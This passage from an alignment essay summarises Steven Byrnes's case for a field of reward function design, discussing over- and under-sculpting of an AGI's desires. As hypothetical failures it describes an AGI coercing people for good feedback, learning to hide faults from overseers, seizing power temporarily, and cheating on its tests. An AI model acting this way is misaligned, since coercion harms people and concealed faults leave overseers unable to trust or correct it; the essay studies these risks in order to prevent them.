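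Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using some techniques in training and different ones in testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. This would help if the techniques fail in different ways. A critic who commented on the essay defending the research expects companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the method.

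### Shaping desires too much or too little

The danger of perfect predictors extends beyond wireheading to any error in a reward function. Byrnes uses "over-sculpting" to mean making an agent's desires fit its reward too closely. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, an AGI whose desires fit the reward perfectly might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback.

Designers could instead stop training the AGI's desires at some point. For example, an AGI rewarded when its operators are pleased with its reports might first learn to tell them about faults, and only later learn that they are happier when it leaves out faults they would never discover. Stopping between the two lessons would preserve its habit of honestly reporting faults.

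But stopping learning early leads to under-sculpting. The AGI's desires would depend on which lessons happened to come first, and nothing would correct them in situations its training hadn't covered. It might report faults in machines but have no settled view about faults in its own plans. Byrnes thinks that switching off learning after a fixed time is too crude, and that designers would have to pause it only for certain desires in certain situations.

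His account of compassion includes a pause of this kind, because the predictor that recognises other people learns only when someone is physically present. An AGI might need a similar rule and learn about honesty only from cases its overseers had checked thoroughly. This would keep it from learning through unnoticed lies that lying is rewarded, but the designers would have to know which cases had been checked well enough.

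### A field of reward function design

Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning textbooks explain at length how to maximise a reward but say very little about what the reward should be. In December 2025, he called for a new field, reward function design, to study which reward functions would make a powerful agent care about people. He regards human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions can do this.

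He suggests looking for rewards that make an agent care about how it is acting, and not only about how things turn out. He contrasts the goal that humans remain in control with the goal that humans end up in control. An AGI could achieve the second by seizing power and handing it back a century later, but the first rules that out. He thinks pride has a similar effect in people, because it rewards them for what they are doing and thinking now.

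A reader proposed starting with small models that researchers could analyse mathematically. An AI would learn to use some information while ignoring other information it could also see, much as a programmer might want a coding agent to ignore the answers to its tests. Researchers could then vary the reward and see which versions led the AI to cheat quickly, slowly or never.

Byrnes agrees that some settings will need trial and error, since the strengths of people's innate drives vary and extreme values cause serious problems. But he thinks theory has to come first, because trial and error helps only if some of the reward functions being tested are good. An AI could also pass every test and still have learned the wrong thing. For example, it might develop compassion for the other AIs in its test environment but none for humans.
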